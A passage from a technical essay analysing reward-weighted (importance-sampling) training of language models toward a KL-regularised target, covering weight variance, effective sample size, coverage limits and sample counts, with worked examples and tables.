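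The problem comes from having only one response per prompt, and a better formula can't fix it, because self-normalising over one sample always gives a weight of 1. With several responses to the same prompt, the calculation works as intended. If four responses have rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 4 at $\beta=1$, their weights are about 0.02, 0.04, 0.11 and 0.83, and these don't depend on responses to other prompts. However, the four responses should come from the reference model. UltraFeedback's come from a mixture of other models, so weighting them by $\exp(r/\beta)$ would move the trained model towards a reweighted version of that mixture instead of $\pi^*$.

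## The objection from variance: a few samples carry the estimate

The main objection to reweighting is that the estimate can depend on whether a few heavily weighted responses happen to be sampled, even when several responses to each prompt are drawn from the reference model. How serious this is depends on how far the target is from the reference model.

### Second moment and effective sample size

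Under the reference model the reward weights average exactly 1. The trouble comes from their spread around 1, which has a simple form:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[(w-1)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w^2]-1=\sum_y\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-1=\chi^2(\pi^*\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The left side is the variance of the weights, and the right side is the chi-squared divergence, which also measures how far one distribution is from another. So the second moment of the weights, $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w^2]$, equals $1+\chi^2$.

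Suppose a developer wants the average of some quantity $f$ under the target and has $n$ responses from the reference model. For large $n$, the self-normalised estimate has a variance of about $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w^2(f-\bar f)^2]/n$, where $\bar f$ is the true average. If the size of $f-\bar f$ has little to do with the weight, that is roughly $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w^2]$ times the variance that $n$ direct draws from the target would give. The weighted sample is therefore worth about

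$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx\frac{n}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w^2]}=\frac{n}{1+\chi^2}$$

direct draws, and this number is the effective sample size.

In the four-response example, the second moment is 4.0 at $\beta=1$, so 100 responses have an effective sample size of about 25. At $\beta=0.5$ the second moment is 48.6, and the effective sample size falls to about 2. Response D accounts for 70% of the second moment at $\beta=1$ and 99% at $\beta=0.5$.

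With an effective sample size of 2, the estimate depends almost entirely on how many times D appears in 100 draws. D is absent 37% of the time, appears once 37% of the time, and appears twice or more in the remaining 26%. At $\beta=0.5$ its true share of the target is 0.69, but the estimated share is 0 if D is absent, about 0.69 if it appears once and about 0.82 if it appears twice.

### Normally distributed rewards

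Real prompts have a vast number of possible responses, and a normal distribution is a convenient model of their rewards. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the reward under the reference model, and let $z$ be the number of standard deviations by which a response beats the average. Its reward weight is then

$$w=\exp\!\Big(\frac{\sigma}{\beta}\,z-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta^2}\Big),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w^2]=\exp\!\Big(\frac{\sigma^2}{\beta^2}\Big)$$

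As before, the target gains $\sigma^2/\beta$ in mean reward at a KL divergence of $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$ nats, so the second moment is $\exp(2\,\mathrm{KL})$.

| σ/β | Gain in mean reward | KL (nats) | exp(KL) | Draws per response at or above the target's mean reward | Second moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1σ | 0.5 | 1.6 | 6 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 2σ | 2 | 7.4 | 44 | 55 |
| 3 | 3σ | 4.5 | 90 | 740 | 8,100 |
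| 4 | 4σ | 8 | 2,980 | 31,600 | 8.9 million |

By the second-moment measure, 100 effective samples per prompt require 270 responses in the first row and 890 million in the last. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that, with normal rewards, no policy within $K$ nats of the reference model can gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The exponential target reaches that limit exactly, so no method could achieve the gain in any row with less divergence than the KL column shows.

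The last column's figure of 8.9 million is less reliable. At $\sigma/\beta=4$, the second moment comes mostly from responses about $8\sigma$ above the reference mean. The reference model would produce such a response about once in $10^{15}$ draws, so none will appear in training, and nobody knows whether a reward model's scores are still normal that far out. The aligned model would hardly ever produce one either, because its mean is only $4\sigma$ above the reference mean.

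### Why about exp(KL) samples can be enough

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, avoid this problem by working out how many samples make the estimate probably close to the truth, rather than how many make its variance small. The number is about $\exp(\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}}))$, provided that the logarithm of the weight does not vary too much among responses drawn from $\pi^*$. With far fewer samples, even the simplest estimate, that of the average weight (whose true value is 1), is usually inaccurate. They prove essentially the same result for self-normalised estimates, and a version for exponentially reweighted distributions, which include $\pi^*$.

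The two criteria are two ways of averaging the same quantity. Let $Y$ be a response drawn from the target. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w^2]=\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim\pi^*}[w(Y)],\qquad \exp(\mathrm{KL})=\exp\big(\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim\pi^*}[\log w(Y)]\big)$$

The second moment is the arithmetic mean of the weights of responses drawn from the target, and $\exp(\mathrm{KL})$ is their geometric mean. A few enormous weights can inflate the arithmetic mean without much effect on the geometric mean. Chatterjee and Diaconis illustrate the difference with coin flips. Suppose the target is the number of heads in 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and the samples come from a fair coin. Their formulas give a KL divergence of about 8.2 nats, which implies about 3,700 samples, whereas the variance criterion requires about 2.8 million.

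In the four-response example, $\exp(\mathrm{KL})$ is 1.8 at $\beta=1$ and about 18 at $\beta=0.5$. Both are far below the worst-case sample sizes in the proof by Jiao and colleagues.

But "about $\exp(\mathrm{KL})$" is imprecise. If $s$ is the typical spread of $\log w(Y)$, the theorem doesn't determine whether a sample size between $\exp(\mathrm{KL}-s)$ and $\exp(\mathrm{KL}+s)$ is enough. In *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) prove that, over a sequence of increasingly hard problems, the estimate converges if and only if $w(Y)/n$ tends to zero, meaning that the weight of a typical target response becomes negligible relative to the sample size $n$. For normal rewards, $s=\sigma/\beta$, and the condition becomes $n=\exp(\mathrm{KL}+t)$ with $t$ growing faster than $\sigma/\beta$.

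So $\exp(\mathrm{KL})$ samples are not quite enough for normal rewards, and the shortfall is large at practical sizes. In the last row of the table, $\exp(\mathrm{KL})$ is about 2,980. Half of the normalising constant $Z$ comes from responses that score above the target's mean, but 91% of samples of 2,980 draws contain no such response, so the typical estimate of $Z$ is at most half the true value. A sample of $\exp(\mathrm{KL}+\sigma/\beta)$ draws, about 163,000, would contain around five such responses.

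By that more cautious count, the second moment overstates the number of responses needed by a factor of about 55 at 8 nats and 4.5 at 4.5 nats. At 2 nats, both formulas give 55. The milder theorem helps most when the target is far away, but in that case it still requires more responses than anyone would want to generate for every prompt.

Problems with a checker are easier to assess. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\beta$ is very small. The target is then the reference model conditioned on being right. If the reference model is right with probability $p$, every right answer has weight $1/p$, the second moment is $1/p$, and the KL divergence is $\log(1/p)$. The arithmetic and geometric means agree because the weight is the same for every target response. Beh and colleagues' condition reduces to $np$ becoming large, so the sample should contain many right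 answers. A few dozen responses are enough at a success rate of 10%, but the developer needs tens of thousands at a rate of one in 10,000.

### Why the sample itself is a poor guide

Developers don't know the KL divergence in advance, so they would naturally estimate the effective sample size from the weights they have, as $1/\sum_i\hat w_i^2$. In the four-response example at $\beta=0.5$, this estimate is about 2 when D appears once among 100 draws, which is correct. When D is missing, the estimate rises to about 30, so the sample looks better even though it misses most of the target distribution.

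Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a general result of this kind for the usual test, which declares convergence once the estimated variance falls below a threshold. For any threshold, there is a single sample size by which the test will probably have declared convergence on any problem, however hard. Their bound on that sample size is about $10^{303}$ for a threshold of 0.1, so the theorem is more of a conceptual objection than a practical one. The coin example shows the practical problem, since the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small as the sample grew to a million and gave a false impression of accuracy.

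Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest checking the largest weight's share of the total instead, averaged over repeated samples, and trusting the estimate only when this average is small, say below 0.01. In alignment, an average over many prompts could serve a similar purpose. This is a better test because an undersized sample usually has one weight much larger than the others. It can still fail. In one of their examples, the target puts half its probability on one of a great many outcomes that are equally likely under the proposal. Until that outcome appears, all the weights are equal, so the sample gives no sign of the problem.

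### What a model learns from N responses per prompt

Training is somewhat different from estimating an average from a sample, because a developer has thousands of prompts and the noise from one prompt can cancel the noise from another.

If we knew the true $Z(x)$ for every prompt, this cancellation would help a lot, because the weighted gradient would be correct on average even with one response per prompt. With 100,000 prompts and normal rewards, the effective sample size for estimating what the prompts have in common would be about 1,800 at $\sigma/\beta=2$ and about 12 at $\sigma/\beta=3$. At $\sigma/\beta=4$ it would be about 0.01, so the second-moment formula gives no useful precision there.

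Nobody has the true $Z(x)$, though, and self-normalisation behaves differently. It caps each weight at 1 and gives every prompt a total weight of exactly 1, so a single response can't produce an enormous gradient. The cost is a bias, and its exact form follows from the definitions. Suppose a developer draws $N$ fresh responses each time a prompt comes up. The expected objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^N\hat w_i\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)\Big]=\sum_y p_N(y\mid x)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),\qquad p_N(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^N\hat w_i\,\mathbf 1\{y_i=y\}\Big]$$

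where $\mathbf 1\{y_i=y\}$ is 1 if the $i$-th response is $y$ and 0 otherwise. The distribution $p_N$ is what one gets by drawing $N$ reference responses and picking one with probabilities equal to the normalised weights, which is soft best-of-$N$. The training objective is thus maximum likelihood on $p_N$, and a sufficiently flexible model ends up at $p_N$ and not at $\pi^*$.

With $N=1$ the single weight is always 1, so $p_N$ is the reference model. As $N$ grows, $p_N$ approaches the target, but slowly if the target puts much of its probability on responses that are rare under the reference model. The next table gives the probability of response D under $p_N$.

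| Responses per prompt | D at β = 1 | D at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 3.4% | 3.9% |
| 16 | 8.7% | 14% |
| 100 | 15% | 48% |
| Target | 17% | 69% |

Halving $\beta$ quadruples D's probability under the target, but with four responses per prompt it hardly changes how often the trained model gives D. More prompts wouldn't reduce this bias, because it is the same for every prompt. Only more responses per prompt reduce it.

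Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, prove limits on how far $p_N$ can move. They consider the selection of responses at generation time, but their theorems concern $p_N$ itself and so apply to a model trained to match it. For every $N$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_N\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p_N\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\log N$$

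Finite samples under-align the model, because the first inequality implies that the ideal solution for a finite number of fresh samples is never further from the reference model than the target is. The second inequality limits that distance to 1.39 nats with four responses per prompt, 2.77 with 16 and 4.16 with 64, however small the developer makes $\beta$.

The shortfall can also be measured in reward. A draw from $p_N$ is one of $N$ reference responses, so its expected reward can't exceed that of the best of $N$. For normal rewards, the best response averages $1.03\sigma$ above the reference mean when $N=4$, $1.77\sigma$ when $N=16$ and $2.34\sigma$ when $N=64$. Someone who sets $\sigma/\beta=3$ to gain $3\sigma$ but draws only 16 responses per prompt loses at least two fifths of that gain before training begins.

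How much this matters depends on the strength of the weighting. When $\beta$ is large relative to $\sigma$, expanding the normalised weights shows that the gain in mean reward is about $(1-1/N)\,\sigma^2/\beta$. Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, find the same factor in a regression model where a reward-weighted draw selects one of $k$ predictions. Their high-temperature expansion multiplies the first-order effect of the reward by $1-1/k$ and the second-order effect by $(1-1/k)(1-2/k)$. So when weighting is weak, four responses per prompt give about three quarters of the intended gain. Lowering $\beta$ by a quarter would make up the difference, so a defender of reweighting can reasonably treat the loss as a matter of tuning. No such correction exists when weighting is strong, because of the $\log N$ limit.

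The weights also give a computable estimate of how far $p_N$ has moved. Phan and colleagues use

$$\hat D_N=\log N+\sum_{i=1}^N\hat w_i\log\hat w_i$$

which is 0 when all the weights are equal and approaches $\log N$ when one response takes everything. Its expected value is at least $\mathrm{KL}(p_N\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and exceeds $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$ by less than $\log 2\approx0.69$ nats. They suspect that the true maximum excess is nearer 0.15. In their experiments an average over 16 sets of responses was enough for a reliable upper bound. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) turns the same quantity into an alternative effective sample size, $N/\exp(\hat D_N)$. For the sample of 100 in which D appears once, at $\beta=0.5$, this gives nearly 6 where the usual formula gives 2. Neither version can detect a distant target from a small sample, since $\hat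 D_N$ never exceeds $\log N$. With 16 responses per prompt it will be below 2.8 nats even if the target is 8 nats away.

When rewards are right-or-wrong and all $N$ answers to a prompt are wrong, each gets a weight of $1/N$ and the developer trains on wrong answers. At a success rate of 10% and $N=8$, this happens for 43% of prompts. An easy fix is to skip those prompts. Training is then maximum likelihood on right answers only, which is the correct target for very small $\beta$. The result is still distorted, because prompts the model already handles well count for more.

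### Fresh samples and reused samples

The analysis of $p_N$ assumes new responses at every visit to a prompt. But one of the attractions of reweighting was that a developer could generate and score the responses once and train on them repeatedly. With a fixed sample, the expectation disappears and the objective for a prompt is simply

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat w_i\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

The best solution for a flexible enough model gives each sampled response $y_i$ probability $\hat w_i$ and every other response probability zero. In the four-response example at $\beta=0.5$, if a developer's 100 draws included D twice, the model would be trained to give D 82% of the time. It would be trained never to give D if the draws missed it.

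With real text the effect is more extreme, because each response in the sample is usually unique. If four responses of 200 tokens each have a log-probability of about −200 nats under the reference model, a model that memorises them and puts all its probability on them is between about 199 and 200 nats from the reference model. With four fresh responses at each visit, the limit was 1.39 nats. So fresh samples leave the model too close to the reference model, while a fixed sample can take it far beyond the target if training goes on long enough.

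Actual training falls between these extremes. A few passes over many prompts don't let a model memorise every response, and what it learns from one prompt carries over to similar ones, which averages out some of the noise. There is little direct evidence on how quickly noise in the weights becomes harmful. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) offers related evidence from small models trained from scratch. GRPO with several passes over each batch needed an explicit KL penalty, and without one its error rose over training when rewards were sparse. The paper's own method fits the model to a target distribution by cross-entropy and, according to the paper, keeps the model near its data without such a penalty. This is plausible, since a fixed target gives the loss a definite minimum where the model can stop. But a target calculated from a handful of responses includes their noise, so the minimum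 does too.

### How far alignment actually moves a model

How serious the objection is depends on the KL divergence between useful targets and the reference model. The clearest figures come from best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. If no two responses tie, its divergence from the reference model is $\log n-(n-1)/n$ nats, so it can be calculated exactly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) went up to $n=1{,}000$ with GPT-3 models, and then to 60,000 to test a prediction. Aouad and colleagues went up to 8,192 with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The last column below gives the second moment for an exponential target with the same divergence, assuming normally distributed rewards.

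| Best of n | KL (nats) | exp(KL) | Second moment at the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 370 | 140,000 |
| 8,192 | 8.0 | 3,000 | 9.1 million |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 22,000 | 490 million |

The third column is always about $n/e$, which makes sense because matching the best of 1,000 responses takes on the order of that many responses. The best-of-$n$ distribution has a second moment of only about $n/2$, or 500 for $n=1{,}000$, because no response is more than $n$ times as likely under it as under the reference model. An exponential target at the same distance from the reference model has a second moment of 140,000. This difference is another reason not to treat the second moment as the number of samples required.

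Reinforcement learning moves models much further than best-of-$n$ does. Gao and colleagues found that PPO used far more KL for a comparable amount of optimisation, and that without a penalty the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Reweighting only has to match the reward, so putting these KL values into $\exp(\mathrm{KL})$ would wrongly make it look hopeless. Since $\pi^*$ reaches its expected reward at the smallest possible KL, any extra KL in a reinforcement learning run with the same reward comes from changes that didn't raise the reward. For normal rewards, a gain of $g\sigma$ needs only $g^2/2$ nats. By the conservative estimate of $\exp(\mathrm{KL}+\sigma/\beta)$, reweighting needs about 55 responses per prompt for a gain of $2\sigma$ and 1,800 for $3\sigma$.

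The measurements for reinforcement learning are also hard to compare with one another. The obvious way to estimate the KL divergence is to average $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses from the trained model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that this average has high variance and can be negative, which a true KL divergence never is, and averages half the squared log ratio instead. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) points out that the squared version is biased and approximates a different divergence.

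The bias is small when the ratios are close to 1, as they tend to be for single tokens, but it can be huge for whole responses. With normal rewards and a true divergence of 8 nats, half the mean squared log ratio is 40. Exponentiating 40 instead of 8 raises the estimated number of samples needed from about 3,000 to about $10^{17}$. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) reports much steadier values from a lower-variance method, tested on a GPT-2 model before and after fine-tuning towards positive film reviews. Converting a published KL value to a sample count therefore requires knowing which formula produced the value.

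There may also be a limit to how much divergence is worth having. Aouad and colleagues study a simplified setting in which responses have independent normal rewards, and developers learn about them from $M$ pairwise comparisons, with a fraction $p$ of all responses relevant to any given prompt. They prove that the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Moving further than $K=\log(1+2pM)$ nats can't raise this limit. At that point $\exp(K)$ is $1+2pM$, so reweighting needs about twice as many samples as there are relevant comparisons in the reward model's training data, though the theorem gives this number only roughly. Their largest dataset had 300,000 comparisons over 1,000 prompts. If only one comparison in a thousand is relevant to a new prompt, $K$ is 6.4 nats and reweighting needs about 600 samples. If all of them are relevant, $K$ is 13.3 nats and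 it needs about 600,000.

That range is too wide to be conclusive, and real reward models generalise between similar responses, which the simplified setting rules out. The experiments do support the idea that useful optimisation grows slowly with data. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons from a much larger reward model, which stood in for people, and recorded the highest true reward that best-of-$n$ reached. For the smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, and $\log M$ explained 99.0%. The fit was nearly the same when they repeated the test with exponential weights on 8,192 reference responses to each of 128 prompts, which is self-normalised importance sampling with a large sample.

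## The objection from coverage: responses that never appear

A reward weight can only multiply a response that is already in the sample, so a good response that the reference model doesn't happen to produce adds nothing to the weighted loss, however large its weight would have been. Missing responses and high variance both arise because some responses are rare under the reference model and common under the target. Developers can reduce the variance by handling the sampled weights more carefully, but no change to the weights can add a missing response.

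### A sample without the best response

In the four-response example, D, the best response, is missing from 37% of samples of 100 and from 90% of samples of 10. Suppose that $\beta=1$, D is missing and the other three responses appear in their usual proportions. The self-normalised estimate of the target is then

$$\hat\pi(A)=\frac{0.500}{2.719}\approx0.18,\qquad \hat\pi(B)=\frac{0.815}{2.719}\approx0.30,\qquad \hat\pi(C)=\frac{1.404}{2.719}\approx0.52$$

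The weights give A, B and C the correct proportions relative to one another, but they divide D's 17% of the target among those three. A model that matched this estimate would average a reward of 1.33. That is well above the reference model's 0.72, so the developer would have no obvious reason to suspect that the true target averages 1.78.

The effective sample size does not help detect that D is missing. Its estimate rises without D, as it did at $\beta=0.5$, here from about 25 to about 57. Someone who knew $Z$ would have a clue, since the true reward weights average 1 under the reference model but only about 0.84 in samples that lack D. Self-normalisation removes this clue by rescaling the weights to sum to 1 whatever is missing.

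### Formal support and practical coverage

Importance sampling requires the model being sampled to give positive probability to every response that the target can produce. Language models meet this condition almost automatically, because the function that turns their outputs into next-token probabilities never returns exactly zero, but sampling settings that discard all but the most likely tokens break it. The condition guarantees that the weighted estimate eventually converges. It doesn't determine how long that takes, because a response with a probability of $10^{-40}$ satisfies it as well as one with a probability of 0.1.

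*Primitives and Paths* (2026) points out that a finite sample cannot distinguish a response with zero probability from one with very small probability. If 1,000 draws contain no right answer, a developer can be 95% confident that the reference model's success rate is below about 0.3%. A few thousand more draws would help if the rate is one in 500, but not if it is one in $10^{20}$.

### Response coverage and the number of samples

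Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure practical coverage by how often a model produces a best response. Let $\mathcal{Y}^\star_x$ be the set of responses to prompt $x$ with the highest reward. The response coverage of the reference model is

$$C=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\mathcal{Y}^\star_x\mid x)}\right]$$

For each prompt, the fraction is the expected number of draws until a best response first appears, and $C$ averages this over prompts. A larger $C$ means worse coverage.

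A bound on the sample size follows quickly. If the best responses to a prompt have total probability $p$, all $N$ draws miss them with probability

$$(1-p)^N\le e^{-pN}\le\frac{1}{pN}$$

The right-hand side averages to $C/N$ over prompts. With $N=C/\varepsilon$ responses per prompt, the sample for a random prompt therefore includes a best response with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. Huang, Jiang and colleagues use this argument for best-of-$N$, but it also applies to reweighting, which needs a best response in its sample too.

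The bound can be very loose. If every prompt were like the four-response example, $C$ would be 100, and the formula would call for 2,000 draws to get a miss rate of 5%, when 299 are enough. A few very hard prompts can also raise the average sharply. Suppose the reference model finds a best response half the time on 99% of prompts and once in a million draws on the other 1%. Then $C$ is about 10,000, and the formula calls for 500,000 draws per prompt to get a miss rate of 2%. Seven draws are enough, because the miss rate stays under 2% even if the model fails on all the hard prompts.

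Drawing the best response at least once is also easier than giving it the right probability. At $\beta=0.5$, most samples of 100 include D, but a model trained on such samples would still produce D too rarely.

### Density-ratio coverage

Reweighting aims at $\pi^*$, which may give the best response only a modest probability. A measure that compares the two distributions directly is often more relevant. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use two such measures, which for the target $\pi^*$ are

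$$C_{\text{avg}}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],\qquad C_{\max}=\max_y\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The density ratio in both $C_{\text{avg}}$ and $C_{\max}$ is the reward weight. $C_{\text{avg}}$ is therefore the second moment of the weights, $1+\chi^2$, which earlier determined the effective sample size, and $C_{\max}$ is the largest weight. The table gives all three measures for the four-response example.

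| Measure | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average density ratio | 4.0 | 48.6 | 100 |
| Largest density ratio | 16.7 | 69 | 100 |
| Response coverage | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Response coverage does not depend on $\beta$, only on how often the reference model gives D. The density ratios are much smaller when the weighting is mild. All three measures agree when the target puts all its probability on the best response. For a right-or-wrong reward, they also all equal $1/p$ when the target is the reference model conditioned on being right, where $p$ is the probability that the reference model is right.

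Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, prefer a measure that one extreme ratio can't dominate. Their coverage profile is the share of the target that lies on responses with a density ratio of at least $N$:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N=\mathbb{P}_{x,\;y\sim\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\ge N\right]$$

At $\beta=0.5$ in the example, this is 0.69 for $N=50$ and zero for $N=100$. The profile measures how much of the target a given number of samples is likely to miss, so the 1% of hopeless prompts above could raise it by at most 0.01.

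### How coverage limits sampling

Chen and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is sufficient for best-of-$N$ to succeed and, in the worst case, necessary. For rewards between 0 and 1, if $\mathrm{Cov}_M$ is at most one half and $N$ is at least $2M\log(1/\varepsilon)$, the expected reward of best-of-$N$ is within $\mathrm{Cov}_M+\varepsilon$ of the target's. Conversely, for any reference model and target, there is a right-or-wrong reward for which the expected reward of best-of-$N$ is at least $\tfrac12\mathrm{Cov}_{2N}$ below the target's.

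The proof of the lower bound carries over to reweighting. For one prompt, let $S$ be the set of responses whose reward weight is at least $2N$, so that their probability under the reference model is at most $1/(2N)$ of their probability under the target. The chance that any of $N$ draws falls in $S$ is at most $N$ times the chance for a single draw. Every draw from $p_N$, the distribution that a model learns from $N$ fresh responses per prompt, is one of $N$ reference responses. Hence

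$$p_N(S\mid x)\;\le\;N\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(S\mid x)\;\le\;\tfrac12\,\pi^*(S\mid x)$$

The ideal result of training thus gives these responses at most half the probability they should have. For normally distributed rewards with $\sigma/\beta=3$ and 16 responses per prompt, $S$ holds about 63% of the target probability, so the shortfall is at least 32 percentage points. With 1,000 responses per prompt, the shortfall is still at least 7 percentage points.

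Chen and colleagues prove their lower bound with a worst-case reward, which is 1 for responses in $S$ and 0 for the rest. How much the bound should worry a developer depends on how realistic that reward is. It is fairly natural when the target is $\pi^*$, because the reward weight rises with the reward, so $S$ is the set of responses that score above some threshold. It could be contrived for an arbitrary target, whose poorly covered responses might be no better than the others.

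Huang, Block and colleagues prove limits for a broader class of algorithms, which may draw responses from the reference model and use their scores and probabilities in any way. Even when the average density ratio is small, an algorithm with $N$ draws can get about $1/N$ less reward than the target policy, ignoring logarithmic factors. The result holds for $N$ up to about $1/\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$, where $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ is the root-mean-square error of the reward model on reference responses. For example, suppose the target policy puts 1% of its probability on responses that the reference model gives once in 10,000 draws. These responses add only $0.01^2/0.0001=1$ to the average density ratio, but a sample of 100 contains none of them 99% of the time.

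Their other lower bound holds no matter how many responses the algorithm draws. For any coverage level $C_{\text{avg}}$ of at least 16 that the reference model allows, some combination of true reward and reward model makes the algorithm lose at least $\tfrac14\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}\sqrt{C_{\text{avg}}}$ of true reward. This is because a reward model can be wrong by $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}\sqrt{C_{\text{avg}}}$ on responses that appear once in $C_{\text{avg}}$ draws without its average error exceeding $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$. With an average error of 0.05 and a coverage of 100, the error on those responses can reach 0.5. Extra sampling therefore solves only part of a coverage problem, because it also produces responses whose scores may be unreliable.

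Huang, Block and colleagues also consider sampling exactly from $\pi^*$ by rejection, which draws reference responses and accepts each with a probability proportional to its exponentiated reward. They put the number of draws needed at about $\exp(r_{\max}/\beta)$ in general. For the example, that is 55 at $\beta=1$ and about 3,000 at $\beta=0.5$, but the averages are only 16.7 and 69, respectively, because responses are accepted often when $Z$ is large.

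Relaxing the goal or allowing more flexible learners doesn't remove the worst cases. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) considers targets of the same form as $\pi^*$, a base distribution times a weight, and requires only a distribution that covers about three quarters of the target reasonably well. In the hardest family of problems with $L+2$ outcomes, either the number of draws or the coverage coefficient must still grow as a power of $L$. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) lets the learner use its access to the base model to choose which responses to score, and proves that the number of scores needed can still grow exponentially in the worst case when only complete responses receive a reward. These results rule out a general guarantee, but they don't establish that ordinary prompts are nearly as hard.

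### Long responses

Coverage can worsen very quickly as responses get longer. If a good response requires $T$ steps, and the reference model gets each step right with probability $p$ given that the earlier steps were right, the model produces the whole response with probability $p^T$, so response coverage is $p^{-T}$.

| Necessary steps | p = 0.8 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.3 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
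| 50 | 70,000 | 190 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 4.9 billion | 38,000 | 2.7 |
| 200 | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 billion | 7.5 |

A model that is right 90% of the time at each of 100 steps completes the task about once in 38,000 attempts. A sample of 64 responses would include a success on about 0.2% of such prompts. Raising per-step accuracy to 99% brings the expected number of attempts below three, so for long tasks a moderately better reference model helps far more than a larger sample.

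*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same calculation for models that reward their own most likely response. If the most likely token at each of $H$ steps has probability at most $\alpha$, the coverage of that response is at least about $\alpha^{-H}$.

However, the full token count should not go into this formula, because most tokens are nearly certain given the text before them. Chen and colleagues suggest counting only the "pivotal" tokens, where the model has a real choice. A response of 1,000 tokens with 20 pivotal choices, each right with probability 0.8, has a coverage of about 87. A problem may also have many valid solutions, whose probabilities add up. When only the final answer matters, the relevant probability is that of reaching it by any route, including flawed reasoning.

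Chen and colleagues tested the effect of length by training small transformers to find paths through graphs of 8, 16 and 24 layers. The sequence-level KL divergence from the training distribution grew in proportion to the number of layers, but the coverage profile hardly changed. In 94% of the graphs only one path was valid, and the models learned to follow it reliably, so $p$ was close to 1 and length did little harm, as the formula predicts. The KL divergence came largely from a small share of harder graphs that the models never learned. The experiment measured coverage of the training data, which is a milder test than coverage of a target that favours rare responses.

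### Does generalisation fill the gaps?

Defenders of reweighting can reply that the objection treats each prompt separately, but a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them. Suppose a developer draws four responses to each of 10,000 prompts, and on each prompt the reference model gives a D-like response 1% of the time. About 96% of the prompts will have no such response, but the whole dataset will contain about 400. If these responses have something in common, such as checking the arithmetic before answering, the model could learn from 400 heavily weighted examples to do it on every prompt.

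Theory gives this reply some support. Huang, Jiang and colleagues analyse models that adjust weights on fixed pre-trained features, with rewards that are linear in the same features. For a simplified PPO, they bound the total number of samples by a quantity proportional to $C$ and roughly proportional to the number of features. The bound doesn't depend on the number of prompts. They note that similar guarantees already exist for fine-tuning on reward-filtered samples from the base model, which is close to reweighting with a small $\beta$. But they assume that learning transfers between prompts, so the theorem can't show that it does in real networks. The bound also still grows with $C$, so sharing parameters spreads the extra samples that poor coverage requires over the dataset but doesn't eliminate them.

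Fu and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion from the opposite direction, with a lower bound on the failure rate. They construct problems on which any algorithm that does a single round of self-rewarding training, on $n$ samples in total, fails at a rate of at least about $\sqrt{\kappa\log|\Pi|/n}$. Here $\kappa$ is the response coverage of the model's own top-ranked response and $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate models. If $\kappa\log|\Pi|$ is as large as $n$, one round can't be reliable, even though the algorithm may combine what it learns from all the prompts.

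Pooling also can't fix the bias from self-normalised weights, because that bias is the same for every prompt. With four responses per prompt at $\beta=1$, a network that generalises perfectly will give D-like responses even on prompts whose samples had none, but only 3.4% of the time instead of 17%.

Good results for ordinary maximum likelihood don't transfer directly to reweighting, either. Chen and colleagues prove that a model fitted to enough data covers the distribution the data came from, even if some responses never appeared in the sample. Part of the argument is that missing responses are probably rare in that distribution, so ignoring them does little harm. In reweighting, the missing responses are rare under the reference model but may be common under the target, so ignoring them can lose most of the available gain.

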